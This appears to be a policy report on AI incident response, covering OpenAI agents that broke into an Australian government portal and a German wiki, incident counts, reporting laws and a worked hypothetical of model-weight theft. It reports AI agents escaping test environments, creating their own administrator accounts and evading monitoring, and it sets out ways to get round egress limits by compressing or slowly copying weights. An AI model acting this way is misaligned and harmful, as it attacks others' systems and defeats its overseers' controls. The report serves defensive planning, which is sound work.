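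OpenAI sent its notice at 2.42 am Australian time to an inbox for tips from the public. Services Australia checked the inbox daily but missed the email on the first day and opened it almost 36 hours after it arrived. Analysts began testing the claim on Monday 14 September and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday with help from the agency's testers. They rated the impact as low and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency. They then took the portal offline at 6 pm. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September after a call with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

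The flaw therefore stayed open for at least 34 days after OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI was responsible for 29 of those days and Services Australia for between five and six. Albanese complained with good reason that OpenAI had taken "way too long", but his own government would have lost less time if someone had been responsible for reading that inbox every few hours.

The choice of inbox was probably an honest mistake. Such addresses are for outsiders reporting a flaw, and the email described a "security vulnerability". But OpenAI was reporting that its own software had already used the flaw to break in. A phone call to the Australian Signals Directorate would have made that obvious.

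### What OpenAI did with the month

OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more before it spoke to those affected, and had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He added that staff had thought of the incident as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

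Searching the logs for signs of patient data could have taken some time. By October OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and had told more than 100 organisations about incidents.

This doesn't explain why the first message had to wait for the results. The email named the affected service, described roughly how the model had got in and listed what it had read. OpenAI presumably knew much of that when it recorded the incident. Services Australia could examine its own servers, and its analysts needed only two working days to confirm the flaw once they started. Kwon also agreed that the agency might never have found the breach without the email, so OpenAI couldn't assume anyone else would notice it.

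There is still no account of who had the case between 12 August and 10 September, or whether anyone proposed sending the notice sooner. OpenAI finished and published its long report on Hugging Face in those weeks, so the people who could have approved the notice may have been busy. If they were, a rule with a deadline would have been most useful then.

Kwon apologised. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI will now notify affected organisations immediately and send them regular updates, and that it is reviewing agent tests back to November 2025. OpenAI told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Kwon credited the quick notice to real-time monitoring, which now raises an alarm when a model uses the internet in an unintended way.

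A training run can continue for hours after an alert is raised. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* gives a timeline of the 20 September incident, in which an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic cut-off failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand, well beyond the half hour that OpenAI's new procedure allows for deciding on a pause.

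### Tens of thousands of incidents

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* (Axios, 26 September) that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Her unnamed sources said the total could grow much larger.

An incident in this count is any case in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Examples include escaping a test environment, hijacking a website, setting up a message board and trying to avoid monitoring. The count includes failed and successful attempts, both inside the labs and on the internet. Some incidents come from tests similar to red-teaming, in which staff deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Most aren't known to have harmed anyone.

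So the number is a poor measure of how many organisations AI models have broken into. Mills notes that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests, which Anthropic had designed so that the model could not solve the task without escaping. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 "incidents", all of them expected. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found four serious break-ins.

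The number is more useful for estimating the work involved. If there are 30,000 incidents and each takes 20 minutes to assess, the review would take 10,000 hours, or about five years for one person. In a queue sorted by date, a case like Medicare could wait for months. Labs should first assess cases that touched someone else's system and may have left it exposed, then those that mainly interest researchers.

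OpenAI's rules for publishing incidents put such cases last. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that the company drew up the rules after agents wrote about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. OpenAI confirmed that episode only after Reuters reported it. Fortune (2026) cites employees who told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

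Under its new rules, OpenAI publishes simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, take longer. Publishing these cases later makes sense, because announcing a flaw before the owner fixes it helps attackers, but it would be wrong to delay telling the owner privately. When the minister's staff in Canberra read about the new deadlines, they worried that OpenAI might announce the Medicare breach before the government was ready.

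### Who has to be told, and by when

Three sets of rules on reporting AI incidents are most relevant to these cases:

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, an authority such as the police |
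| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same definition | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A serious incident involving the model | 5 days after becoming aware of a serious cybersecurity breach; 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |

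Arnold and Llerena concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that the Hugging Face breach arguably fell outside the American laws. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, with four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. Under California's SB 53, a lab would not have to report even the theft of its best model's weights unless the theft led to death or injury.

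The fourth category covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, even if no harm results. Arnold and Llerena thought the behaviour arguably fell outside such a test, since OpenAI had asked for hacking but not for an attack on a real company. They were less sure about deception, because the agents may simply have used every available means, and they considered the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet.

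They wrote in July, before OpenAI's detailed report, and the case for a duty to report has since become somewhat stronger. The agents created their own administrator accounts, which is good evidence that they subverted controls, though not that they deceived anyone. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if they could cause damage on that scale. A lawyer could argue that hundreds of agents breaking into a company together demonstrate such a risk. If the law applied, OpenAI had 15 days to report from 20 July, when it made the connection, so the deadline was 4 August.

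The EU code fits the Hugging Face case better because it is meant to cover cyberattacks by a model, among other things. OpenAI is a full signatory, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A five-day deadline counted from 20 July would have fallen on 25 July. OpenAI made a public announcement on 21 July, within that period, but the code requires a report to the authorities, which an announcement does not replace. OpenAI could still dispute whether the duty extends to an unreleased research model.

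The Medicare breach almost certainly wasn't reportable under SB 53, because nobody was hurt and nothing published suggests that the agent tried to deceive OpenAI. If the law had applied, the deadline would have been 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to the Australian government. New York's law uses the same definition and wasn't yet in force. Under the EU code, OpenAI would have had until 17 August to report the breach if it counted as serious. That is doubtful, because the victim rated the impact as low and was outside the EU.

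None of these three rules would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia. They require reports to regulators, who may not pass the information on to the victim. Data protection laws often require notice to those affected, but mainly when personal data is involved, and this portal had none. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. The most useful addition would be a duty to warn the owner of the affected system.

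Deadlines that start at discovery also don't make labs discover incidents sooner. Anthropic's January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, and no deadline began during that time. A strict duty to report might even discourage a lab from looking, since each search can turn up more incidents to report. Arnold and Llerena raise a similar worry about risk assessments and suggest setting minimum requirements for them. A law could likewise require labs to search their test records at regular intervals.

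### Early notice on thin evidence

Altman described the difficulty as balancing transparency against "gaining a clear understanding from petabytes of agent activity logs", in a post quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. Some early notices will turn out to be wrong, and someone has to search their logs for each one. If labs warned organisations about every entry in a backlog of tens of thousands, the recipients would soon stop taking the warnings seriously, as the guards at Y-12 did with alarms.

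How long a lab should check before it writes depends on how likely the break-in is to be real. The formula for needless stops works here too, with the cost of a false warning to the recipient, N, in place of the cost of a stop, and the cost of leaving a flaw open for t days at D per day in place of the loss. If q is the probability that the break-in is real, writing at once is better when

q > N / (N + D × t).

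If N is $20,000 and D is $5,000, both invented figures, a one-day check is worth doing unless the lab is already more than 80% sure that the intrusion is real. For a 29-day check, the threshold falls to about 12%. OpenAI's staff must have been well above that once they had documented the Medicare incident. A lab can sensibly spend a day confirming that the transcript shows a real intrusion, but it should send the first notice before spending a month measuring the full extent.

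Anthropic published within a week of starting its search, and in its haste it missed an incident and explained its models' behaviour too generously. But the victims who received a notice in July were better off for having it then, because they could act without knowing why Claude had attacked them. The missed incident came to light because Anthropic was preparing to share its records with METR. The mistakes mostly misled the public, and Anthropic corrected them within six weeks.

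A first notice should therefore include only what the recipient can use: which system was affected, when, how the intruder got in, which credentials to replace and whom to call. Claims about motive, or about what definitely did not happen, are much more likely to need correcting and can wait. Arnold and Llerena likewise recommend sending regulators a simple notice first and the details later when a full report would interfere with the response. The EU code already sets out an initial report, followed by updates and a final report.

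Publication can reasonably come later than private notice. Services Australia's head of information security wanted OpenAI to agree to publish nothing without mutual consent, which is understandable while a flaw is unfixed. But without a time limit, such an agreement would let either side keep a breach secret indefinitely. Security researchers usually avoid this by telling the software maker up front when they will publish, often after 90 days, and a lab could include such a date in its first notice.

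## A theft of model weights, worked through hour by hour

No AI developer appears to have published an account of how it responded to the theft of a frontier model's weights, so this section uses a hypothetical lab. The lab's best model is stored in files that total one terabyte, enough for a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) at one byte each. Karvonen (2024) wrote in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* that models could already have trillions of parameters, so one terabyte is on the small side. A larger model would take proportionally longer to copy at the same transfer speed, giving the lab more time to respond.

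### The race between the copy and the response

A lab can stop a theft over the network only if it finishes responding before the thief finishes copying:

time to detect + time to decide + time to cut access < file size ÷ outgoing data rate

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the right-hand side is easy to work out:

| Outgoing rate | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Share gone after one hour |
|---|---|---|
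| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | All of it |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 45% |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 4.5% |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 0.5% |

A lab that needs one hour for all three steps is safe only if data can leave at less than about 2.2 gigabits a second. Large data centres often have connections many times faster than that.

An hour is also optimistic. For each response time from earlier cases, the next table gives the lowest outgoing rate at which a thief could have copied the whole terabyte in that time.

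| Case | Time measured | Length | Highest safe rate (megabits a second) | What took longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 20 September 2026 | Agent's first outside contact to end of run | About 2 hours 50 minutes | 790 | Cutting access |
| OpenAI, 19 July 2026 | Alert to first action against the tests | 5 hours 34 minutes | 400 | Deciding |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | First theft to last recorded action | 58 hours | 39 | Getting someone to look |
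| Microsoft, 2023 | Known access to some mailboxes | At least 6 weeks | 2.2 at most | Detecting |
| Google, 2022–23 | Ding's first upload to suspension | 19 months | 0.16 | Detecting |

The comparison is rough because none of these cases involved copying weights. A terabyte leaving a network is easier to notice than a few stolen emails, so the last two rows are probably too pessimistic. The figure for 19 July is too optimistic because it leaves out the time before the alert.

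The last column matters more than the exact rates. In September OpenAI's monitoring and staff reacted within 18 minutes, but the automatic cut-off then failed. Hugging Face's software had picked up signs of the attack, but the warning stayed at low priority over a weekend. A lab that invests only in better detection may still lose most of its time in one of the other steps, so it needs to time all three.

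### What an egress limit buys

Halving the outgoing rate gives a lab as much extra time as doubling the size of the file, and it's often easier than getting people to decide faster at two in the morning. If the hypothetical lab expects to need 24 hours in a bad case, it can work backwards and cap the outgoing rate at about 93 megabits a second.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a preliminary limit on outbound network traffic, which the company introduced along with the model Claude Opus 4. The limit was one of more than 100 new security measures, many of them standard practice elsewhere, but Anthropic singled it out as experimental. The company expected to lower the limit over time, until even a thief who had compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to get the weights out unnoticed. Unusually heavy traffic would trigger an alert,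 and security systems could then block it.

Anthropic reported that setting the limit also improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions, because its staff had to find out which data was leaving the network and why. They regarded the limit as a step towards moving the weights to machines with no outside connection, which they thought might eventually be necessary. The report gives no figure for the limit, so outsiders can't do this calculation for Anthropic. It also dates from May 2025, well before the company delayed a training run to strengthen its defences against theft.

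RAND recommends two measures that make such a limit more effective. From SL2 on, a lab should gather all copies of its weights onto a small number of monitored systems, because a strict limit on one store achieves little if a researcher has left a second copy elsewhere. From SL4 on, hardware should enforce the limit, because an intruder who controls a machine can change its software settings. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained full control of a machine in under six hours.

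The limit is hardest to apply to the machines that serve customers, because they need both the weights and a connection to the outside world. Suppose the hypothetical lab sends its customers a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each. That is 32 megabits a second, or a terabyte every three days, and any lower limit would cut off paying users.

Ryan Greenblatt was more hopeful when he proposed the idea in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. He argued that the servers that answer customers may send out so little data, relative to the model's size, that a limit could keep the weights in even if an attacker fully controlled those servers. If such a limit proves impractical, an attacker would still have to control a substantial part of the outgoing traffic. At the hypothetical lab, a thief using 10% of the traffic would need 29 days to copy out the weights,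 and one using 1% would need more than nine months.

How well an egress limit works depends on how much data a model sends out during its life. According to Karvonen, Greenblatt put the total within a few orders of magnitude of the model's own size. If the total is ten times the model's size, a thief needs a tenth of all the outgoing traffic to steal the weights. If it is a thousand times, the thief needs only a tenth of a percent, which nobody is likely to notice. This may partly explain why the experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed so sharply about egress limits. A strict limit would barely disrupt a research cluster that sends out little data, but it would be impractical for a service that produces video.

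### Four ways round the limit

Brown and Mazeika report in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* that attackers using compression designed for theft, rather than for running a model efficiently, could shrink the weights up to 16 times with little loss of quality. This could shorten a theft from months to days. The hypothetical terabyte then becomes 62.5 gigabytes. At 100 megabits a second, copying it out takes 83 minutes instead of 22 hours, and a one-hour response is fast enough only if the transfer runs below about 140 megabits a second. Sixteen is the top of their range, and a model that its owner already stores compactly may not shrink as much, but a lab that plans around the uncompressed size is assuming that the thief won't compress the weights at all.

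The thief can also copy the weights slowly. Spreading the full copy over 90 days takes only about 1 megabit a second, which may never trigger an alert for sudden surges. To catch this, a lab can cap the total data sent out as well as the rate. If the hypothetical lab investigated whenever a cluster had sent out 20 gigabytes of unexplained data in a month, a thief who stayed under that limit would need just over three months for the compressed copy and more than four years for the full one. By then the model would have lost much of its commercial value, but it would still have all its dangerous abilities.

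Neither cap stops someone from carrying the weights out of the building. Karvonen points out that weights can leave a data centre only through its internet connection or physically, and a drive that holds a terabyte fits in a pocket. RAND therefore asks for regular searches of the premises from SL3, and from SL4 it also asks for a ban on devices near the machines that store the weights.

An insider might raise the limit. Anthropic requires two people for access to its weights. An employee must log in with a physical key and give a reason, a second person must approve the request, and the permission then expires automatically. A lab could apply the same rule to changes in the egress limit and automatically notify someone outside the team that runs the network. However, Anthropic's 2025 standard did not aim to stop states that targeted the company specifically, or insiders who had, or could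 request, access to the systems that process the weights. These attackers are the most likely to be able to change the limit.

### The first hour

Suppose the lab has capped outbound traffic from its research cluster at 100 megabits a second. At 1 am on a Saturday, someone starts copying the weights. At 2 am, the monitoring software alerts the engineer on call to a large, steady flow of data to an outside address that nobody has used before. By then, about 45 gigabytes have left.

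The flow could easily be innocent, such as a researcher moving a dataset before a deadline or a backup going to a new address. The engineer can narrow this down quickly if the lab has prepared a register of planned large transfers and a record of who currently has permission to access the weights. The guards at Y-12 could have used a similar register to check whether a work crew was due. If neither list explains the flow, the chance that it is a theft is far higher than it needs to be to justify a stop that causes little disruption.

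At 2.10 am the engineer reduces the cluster's outgoing limit from 100 megabits a second to 1. The experiments on the cluster continue, and any legitimate transfer slows down rather than stopping. A thief who has already copied 52 gigabytes would need another 88 days to copy the rest of the weights uncompressed. But if the thief compressed them first, 52 gigabytes is more than four fifths of the copy.

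The engineer and a second person now have half an hour to find an innocent explanation, the same limit that OpenAI set for its own staff. If they can't, they disconnect the cluster at 2.40 am. Their authority to do this should be in writing. Gekker and colleagues list clearly defined authority for disruptive steps among the conditions of an effective response, but don't suggest who should hold it. One workable arrangement would give more disruptive steps to more senior people:

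| Step | What it interrupts | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the cluster's outgoing traffic | Large transfers | Engineer on call, alone |
| Disconnect the cluster | Any work that needs outside data | Engineer on call, who tells the head of security at once |
| Block all access to the weights | All work on the model | Head of security or a named deputy |
| Stop serving the model to customers | The lab's income and its customers' work | Chief executive or a named deputy |

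The last step is worth taking only if the thief is copying from the machines that serve customers and the staff can't isolate the affected ones. It could cost the hypothetical lab millions of dollars a day, and some customers may be hospitals or emergency services. O'Brien, Ee and Williams advise developers in *Deployment corrections* (2023) to prepare fallback systems for such customers and to put the right to interrupt service into their contracts. They were writing about dangerous models, but both preparations would also make it easier to cut off a thief, partly because a chief executive who knows that the hospitals have a fallback can decide in minutes.

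### The rest of the night

Responders should disconnect the machines but leave them running. Switching them off would erase anything held only in memory, which may include the programs and keys the intruder used. Responders should also copy the network and access logs to a system the intruder can't reach. At SL4, RAND wants hardware to protect these logs for the same reason it wants hardware to enforce the egress limit.

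Confidential computing, one of the most promising defences, makes this work harder. It keeps the weights encrypted except inside a sealed area of the processor that even administrators and incident responders can't look into. Interviewees from industry and government overwhelmingly told RAND that it was the next step in protecting weights, but Gekker and colleagues mention uncertainty about how to handle incidents under these conditions as one obstacle to its use. A lab should agree with the supplier beforehand on which records it can still get out.

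By 3 am the engineer should have called the head of security, a lawyer and the owner of the cluster. They should talk by phone because the intruder may be reading the company's messages. The next call should go to the company that hosts the outside address. If the thief rented a server there and hasn't yet moved the data elsewhere, the host may be able to disconnect it, and the police may be able to seize it. The chance of recovering the copy this way is small, since a server can forward data as it arrives, but no other call could recover it.

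The lab should notify law enforcement before morning, in a few sentences that the lawyer has drafted in advance. In the United States, that would mean the FBI and CISA. Google waited a week while it worked out what Ding had taken, but in the hypothetical case the thief may be moving the copy between servers during such a delay. Some lawyers will worry that an early report amounts to a confession. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's code of practice does not treat a report of a serious incident as an admission of wrongdoing.

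Meanwhile the security team has to look for other ways the weights could get out, because a thief who notices the slowdown may switch to a second account or another copy. This is the main reason to block access to every store of the weights that night, even though the alert concerned only one cluster.

### If nobody looks until Monday

Now suppose the software rated the alert low priority. The uncompressed copy is complete shortly after 11 pm on Saturday, and staff find the alert at 9 am on Monday. They should still carry out all the steps above, because containment can protect the lab's other models and data. For the stolen model, they have to move on to limiting the damage.

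The staff first need to establish what the thief has. The network records show how much data left, which limits what the thief could have taken. Five gigabytes is too little for even a heavily compressed copy of the whole model, but 63 gigabytes could be all of it. The access logs should show which version the thief read. A version from before safety training may help with requests that the finished model would refuse. The staff should also assume that the thief took any small files within reach, because a gigabyte of code leaves in 13 minutes at 10 megabits a second. That code might include the model's architecture, which the thief needs to run it.

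If the thief copied encrypted files but not the key, the lab can come close to revoking the weights by encrypting its own copies with a new key and then destroying every copy of the old one, including those in backups. The stolen files would then be unreadable unless someone broke the encryption. This works only if the lab knows where all copies of the old key are and can show from its logs that nobody took one, which Microsoft could not show for its signing key.

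The staff then have to replace every password, key and login the intruder could have reached, not only those found in a search of the stolen data. This won't get the weights back, but any credential the staff miss could let the thief return to steal the next model.

The government needs to know what the stolen model can do. The lab will have tested it for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or help with biological weapons, and can hand over the results the same day. It should also explain which safeguards don't work on the stolen copy. Anthropic relies partly on separate software that checks a model's inputs and outputs, and acknowledges that someone running stolen weights on other machines could bypass it.

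The likely targets depend on those abilities. If the model is good at finding flaws in software, the makers of widely used programs and the operators of power grids and hospitals need a warning. The warning is more useful if the lab also lets them use the model, so they can find and repair flaws before the thief does. They would then have the same tool as the thief and possibly more computing power to run it on. But hospitals and small utilities often take months to install a repair, so this access would help some targets much more than others.

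Other AI labs are also likely targets, since the thief may try the same method on them. Gekker and colleagues write that existing channels for sharing security information aren't designed for competing labs to tell each other about AI incidents, and that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, only partly meets this need. They propose a permanent centre for sharing this information, like those in finance and energy. Until one exists, the security heads of the main labs should at least have one another's phone numbers.

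The lab can watch for the stolen model, but not reliably. It could keep a secret list of questions to which its model gives unusual answers, and ask them of any new service that seems suspiciously good. This might catch a company selling access to a slightly altered copy, but it would not catch an intelligence service that runs the model on its own computers, for its own use. Further training might also change the unusual answers.

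A government has more options than the lab, but the United States has not said what it would do. In the survey by Gekker and colleagues, experts rated a national strategy for deterring such thefts as the most important of all the priorities. The strategy would commit the country to responses such as sanctions. They add that the government usually works out who was behind a major attack but has more trouble proving it in public. Deterrence also has to be in place before the theft, because a threat made afterwards can at most discourage the next one.

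Deciding what to publish, and when, is harder than after an ordinary breach. A company that finds a flaw in its software can wait to announce it until the flaw is fixed, but stolen weights have no fix, so the lab has to choose a date. The police may have a good reason for a short delay if they are still chasing the copy, and an early announcement would tell other criminals that there is something to buy. But each day of silence leaves people outside the lab unprepared for attacks that use the model. The hypothetical lab could agree with the authorities on a limit of, say, two weeks. It should then announce which model the thief has, what it can do and whether customers' data is affected, but withhold the details of how the thief got in until other labs have checked for the same weakness.

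### Tested methods and untested ideas

Companies have carried out some of these steps in real breaches, while others exist only as proposals:

| Step | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|
| Disconnecting systems and preserving logs | Routine; Hugging Face and OpenAI both did it in July 2026 |
| Replacing credentials | Routine, but companies often miss some |
| Working out what a thief took | Works if the logs exist; Microsoft's did not |
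| Reporting to law enforcement | Routine; the FBI searched Ding's home a day after Google called |
| Limiting outgoing data | In use at Anthropic, which published no results from a staged theft in its 2025 report |
| Destroying the key to stolen encrypted files | Sound in principle; no known use after a theft of weights |
| Warning likely targets of a stolen model | No precedent for a frontier model |
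| Recognising a stolen model in use | Unproven against a thief who alters or hides it |
| Deterring states | A proposal |

Most tested methods protect what the thief hasn't yet taken, and most steps for responding to a completed theft are untested. A lab with a limited budget should therefore spend most of it on measures that work before the copy is complete. The later steps are still worth preparing, partly because several require little more than a list of contacts and a few drafted pages.

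### What the published plans leave out

Three published plans for AI emergencies show how little work has gone into planning for theft. The most detailed, by O'Brien and colleagues, has four stages adapted from cybersecurity: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. During preparation, a developer sets triggers and decides who has authority to act. During execution, it can block particular users, limit how often they use the model, switch off some of the model's abilities, forbid certain uses or shut the model down.

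All five measures act on the developer's own service. In one of the paper's examples, a company raises the number of requests users may send per hour, and journalists then discover that people are using the model to destabilise a small country's government. The security team brings in the head of security, holds an emergency meeting and restores the old limit for everyone except customers with safety-critical uses. These steps would not affect someone who had stolen the model and was running it elsewhere.

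O'Brien and colleagues accept this, and limit their plan to models that the developer controls through an interface. They describe restrictions on a model that anyone can download as largely unenforceable, and the same is true of a thief's copy. Withdrawing the stolen model from customers would look decisive, and a worried board might well demand it, but the thief would keep the model and people trying to defend themselves would lose access to it. Withdrawal makes sense only if the thief is still copying the weights through the public service, or has tampered with it.

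Zhang and colleagues focus on preventing emergencies and watching for early signs of them, the first two of four phases in China's emergency law. The other two are rescuing people and rebuilding. They compare their proposals to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. They want regulators to require developers to test for dangerous abilities and to decide in advance which safeguards each level of ability will trigger. Better protection of weights could be one of those safeguards. They also describe Chinese guidelines from September 2025 that cover all four phases for generative AI services and sort incidents into four levels of severity. In their summary of the guidelines, they mention tampering with models and hidden backdoors, but not theft.

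The two plans disagree about where extra effort helps most. O'Brien and colleagues assume that tests before release will miss some dangers, so developers need a way to act afterwards. Zhang and colleagues would rather make the emergency less likely. Their view suits theft well, because so few of the later steps have a proven method. But it applies to the time before the copy is complete, and the hours when a thief is copying the weights fall between prevention and recovery. A lab with excellent safeguards and a thorough recovery plan can still lose the weights because nobody on the night shift was allowed to disconnect a cluster.

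Of the three, only Gekker and colleagues treat theft as a type of incident that needs its own plan. They conclude that it falls "largely outside existing frameworks" and lacks clear methods for detection, attribution and repair. They call for standard playbooks that labs test in exercises before adopting them widely. They also differ from the other two on who should lead. They want labs, their suppliers and regulators to coordinate their playbooks, while O'Brien and colleagues mostly address the individual developer and Zhang and colleagues the Chinese regulator.

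Even so, most of the actions that Gekker and colleagues suggest for AI providers are for a model that has gone wrong: retraining it, returning to an earlier version, pausing further training, withdrawing customers' access or restricting what its agents may do. Only one, isolating the servers that run the model, could interrupt a copy in progress. They set no time limit for isolating the servers, although a lab could calculate one from the size of its files and the speed of its connection.

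## Drills for AI incidents and whether drills work

Governments have held several exercises on AI incidents since 2024, and at least two leading labs have promised to hold their own. The exercises with published descriptions were all tabletops. None appears to have measured how long a lab takes to notice that someone is copying its model weights and cut the connection.

### Two American exercises and a playbook

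In June 2024, more than 50 AI experts from government and industry met at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, for the first AI exercise run by CISA, the US cyber defence agency. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* reported that they spent four hours on a simulated cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system. CISA wanted to find out what information companies and agencies could share in such an incident, how they would respond, and where their plans were weak.

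In a four-hour drill with 50 people, each person has less than five minutes to speak on average. That is enough time to discover that two organisations each expect the other to call first, but not to work through any one company's response.

Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, hosted the second exercise later that year, with a scenario set in the financial sector. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure used the exercise to test a draft playbook, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025.

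The playbook mainly covers voluntary information sharing. It lists what a company should tell CISA about an incident and what CISA can do with the report. A lab whose weights were being copied could use it to prepare its call to CISA, but would still need its own procedure for disconnecting the cluster.

CISA says the two exercises helped refine the playbook, which is plausible, since a draft usually improves when 50 people try to use it. The other published evidence of the exercises' value is praise from participants. In CISA's announcement of the first exercise, the head of security at Scale AI said the company was proud to take part. CISA has published the first scenario, so other organisations can reuse it. It does not appear to have published what the participants got wrong in either exercise, which would be more useful to those organisations.

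### Three exercises for European governments

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members during a simulated wave of cyberattacks.

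The exercise had two rounds. In the first, criminals were using a fictional frontier model, FlowGPT, for large-scale attacks. Its developer had government backing, and the government could still put pressure on it. In the second, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and weights anyone could download, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer helped.

The report's summary says that six issues dominated the discussions, although it lists seven:

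- when a wave of attacks becomes a national crisis
- how to act against a developer that the state itself has funded
- how to manage the risk when only the developer can assess the model
- how to prevent misuse of a model that anyone can download
- how to protect critical infrastructure
- how to use the crisis to improve institutions
- how much intelligence to share, and whether to share it only with close allies

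The most useful finding is that, without agreed triggers, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. OpenAI's on-call staff seem to have had a similar difficulty on 27 June 2026. The officials wanted thresholds agreed in advance. They also wanted a review of how exposed their infrastructure was, because without one they couldn't tell whom to help first.

The second round came closest of these exercises to a theft of weights, because in both situations a dangerous model is running where its developer can't switch it off. The officials found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence. That supports the idea that a lab should warn likely targets of a stolen model individually. But the officials were giving their opinions in a simulation, and nobody measured whether the warnings would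 have prevented an attack.

The officials also wanted governments to be able to evaluate AI risks independently. One of the organisers, the AI Security Institute, does this for the British government, so it had an interest in this conclusion. But the officials had good reason to reach it, because in the scenario they had to rely on the developer's own assessment of its model.

### What the labs say about their own drills

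OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) assigned one team to manage "safety drills" and an advisory group to maintain a fast-track process for emergencies. It recommended at least one drill a year. According to a summary quoted in the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the drills were meant to "stress-test against the pressures of our business and our own culture".

That aim was well chosen, because a drill in which a simulated alert threatened a real deadline could have shown how staff would respond to an alert like the one on 27 June.

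It is unclear whether OpenAI ever held these drills. The second version of the framework, from April 2025, does not appear to repeat the promise. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team originally responsible for the drills. OpenAI denied this, according to an update to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Either way, outsiders can't tell who is now responsible for drills.

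In October 2024, Anthropic made a more specific promise in version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy: to develop procedures for several kinds of incident, including a security incident involving model weights, and to run exercises to make sure it was ready. It has since rewritten the policy and does not appear to have published the results of any such exercise.

In October 2026 OpenAI told Axios that it runs "preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. The word "discuss" suggests that these are tabletop exercises. OpenAI gave no dates or results, and Anthropic declined to comment, according to Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident*.

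In the scenarios Axios heard about, escaped AI agents or criminals using a publicly available model launch a cyberattack on banks, the internet, electricity or water. Much of the planning is about how to brief Congress before angry lawmakers write new rules. A company can reasonably practice for the weeks after a disaster, but that practice wouldn't help an engineer who has an hour to stop one.

Technical tests are slightly better documented. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company continuously uses its own models to attack the environments meant to contain them. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training jobs now stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI has a mechanism to stop a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an order.

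Thirty-five seconds would be much faster than the two and a half hours that engineers needed to stop the training run of 20 September by hand. At 1 gigabit a second, only about 4.4 gigabytes can leave in that time. But the 35 seconds start with the order, so they exclude the time people need to notice a problem and decide what to do. Stopping a model's output also doesn't stop a human thief from copying its files. The automatic cut-off that failed in September was presumably expected to work too, so a record of how often the new mechanism met its target in unannounced tests would be much better evidence than the target itself.

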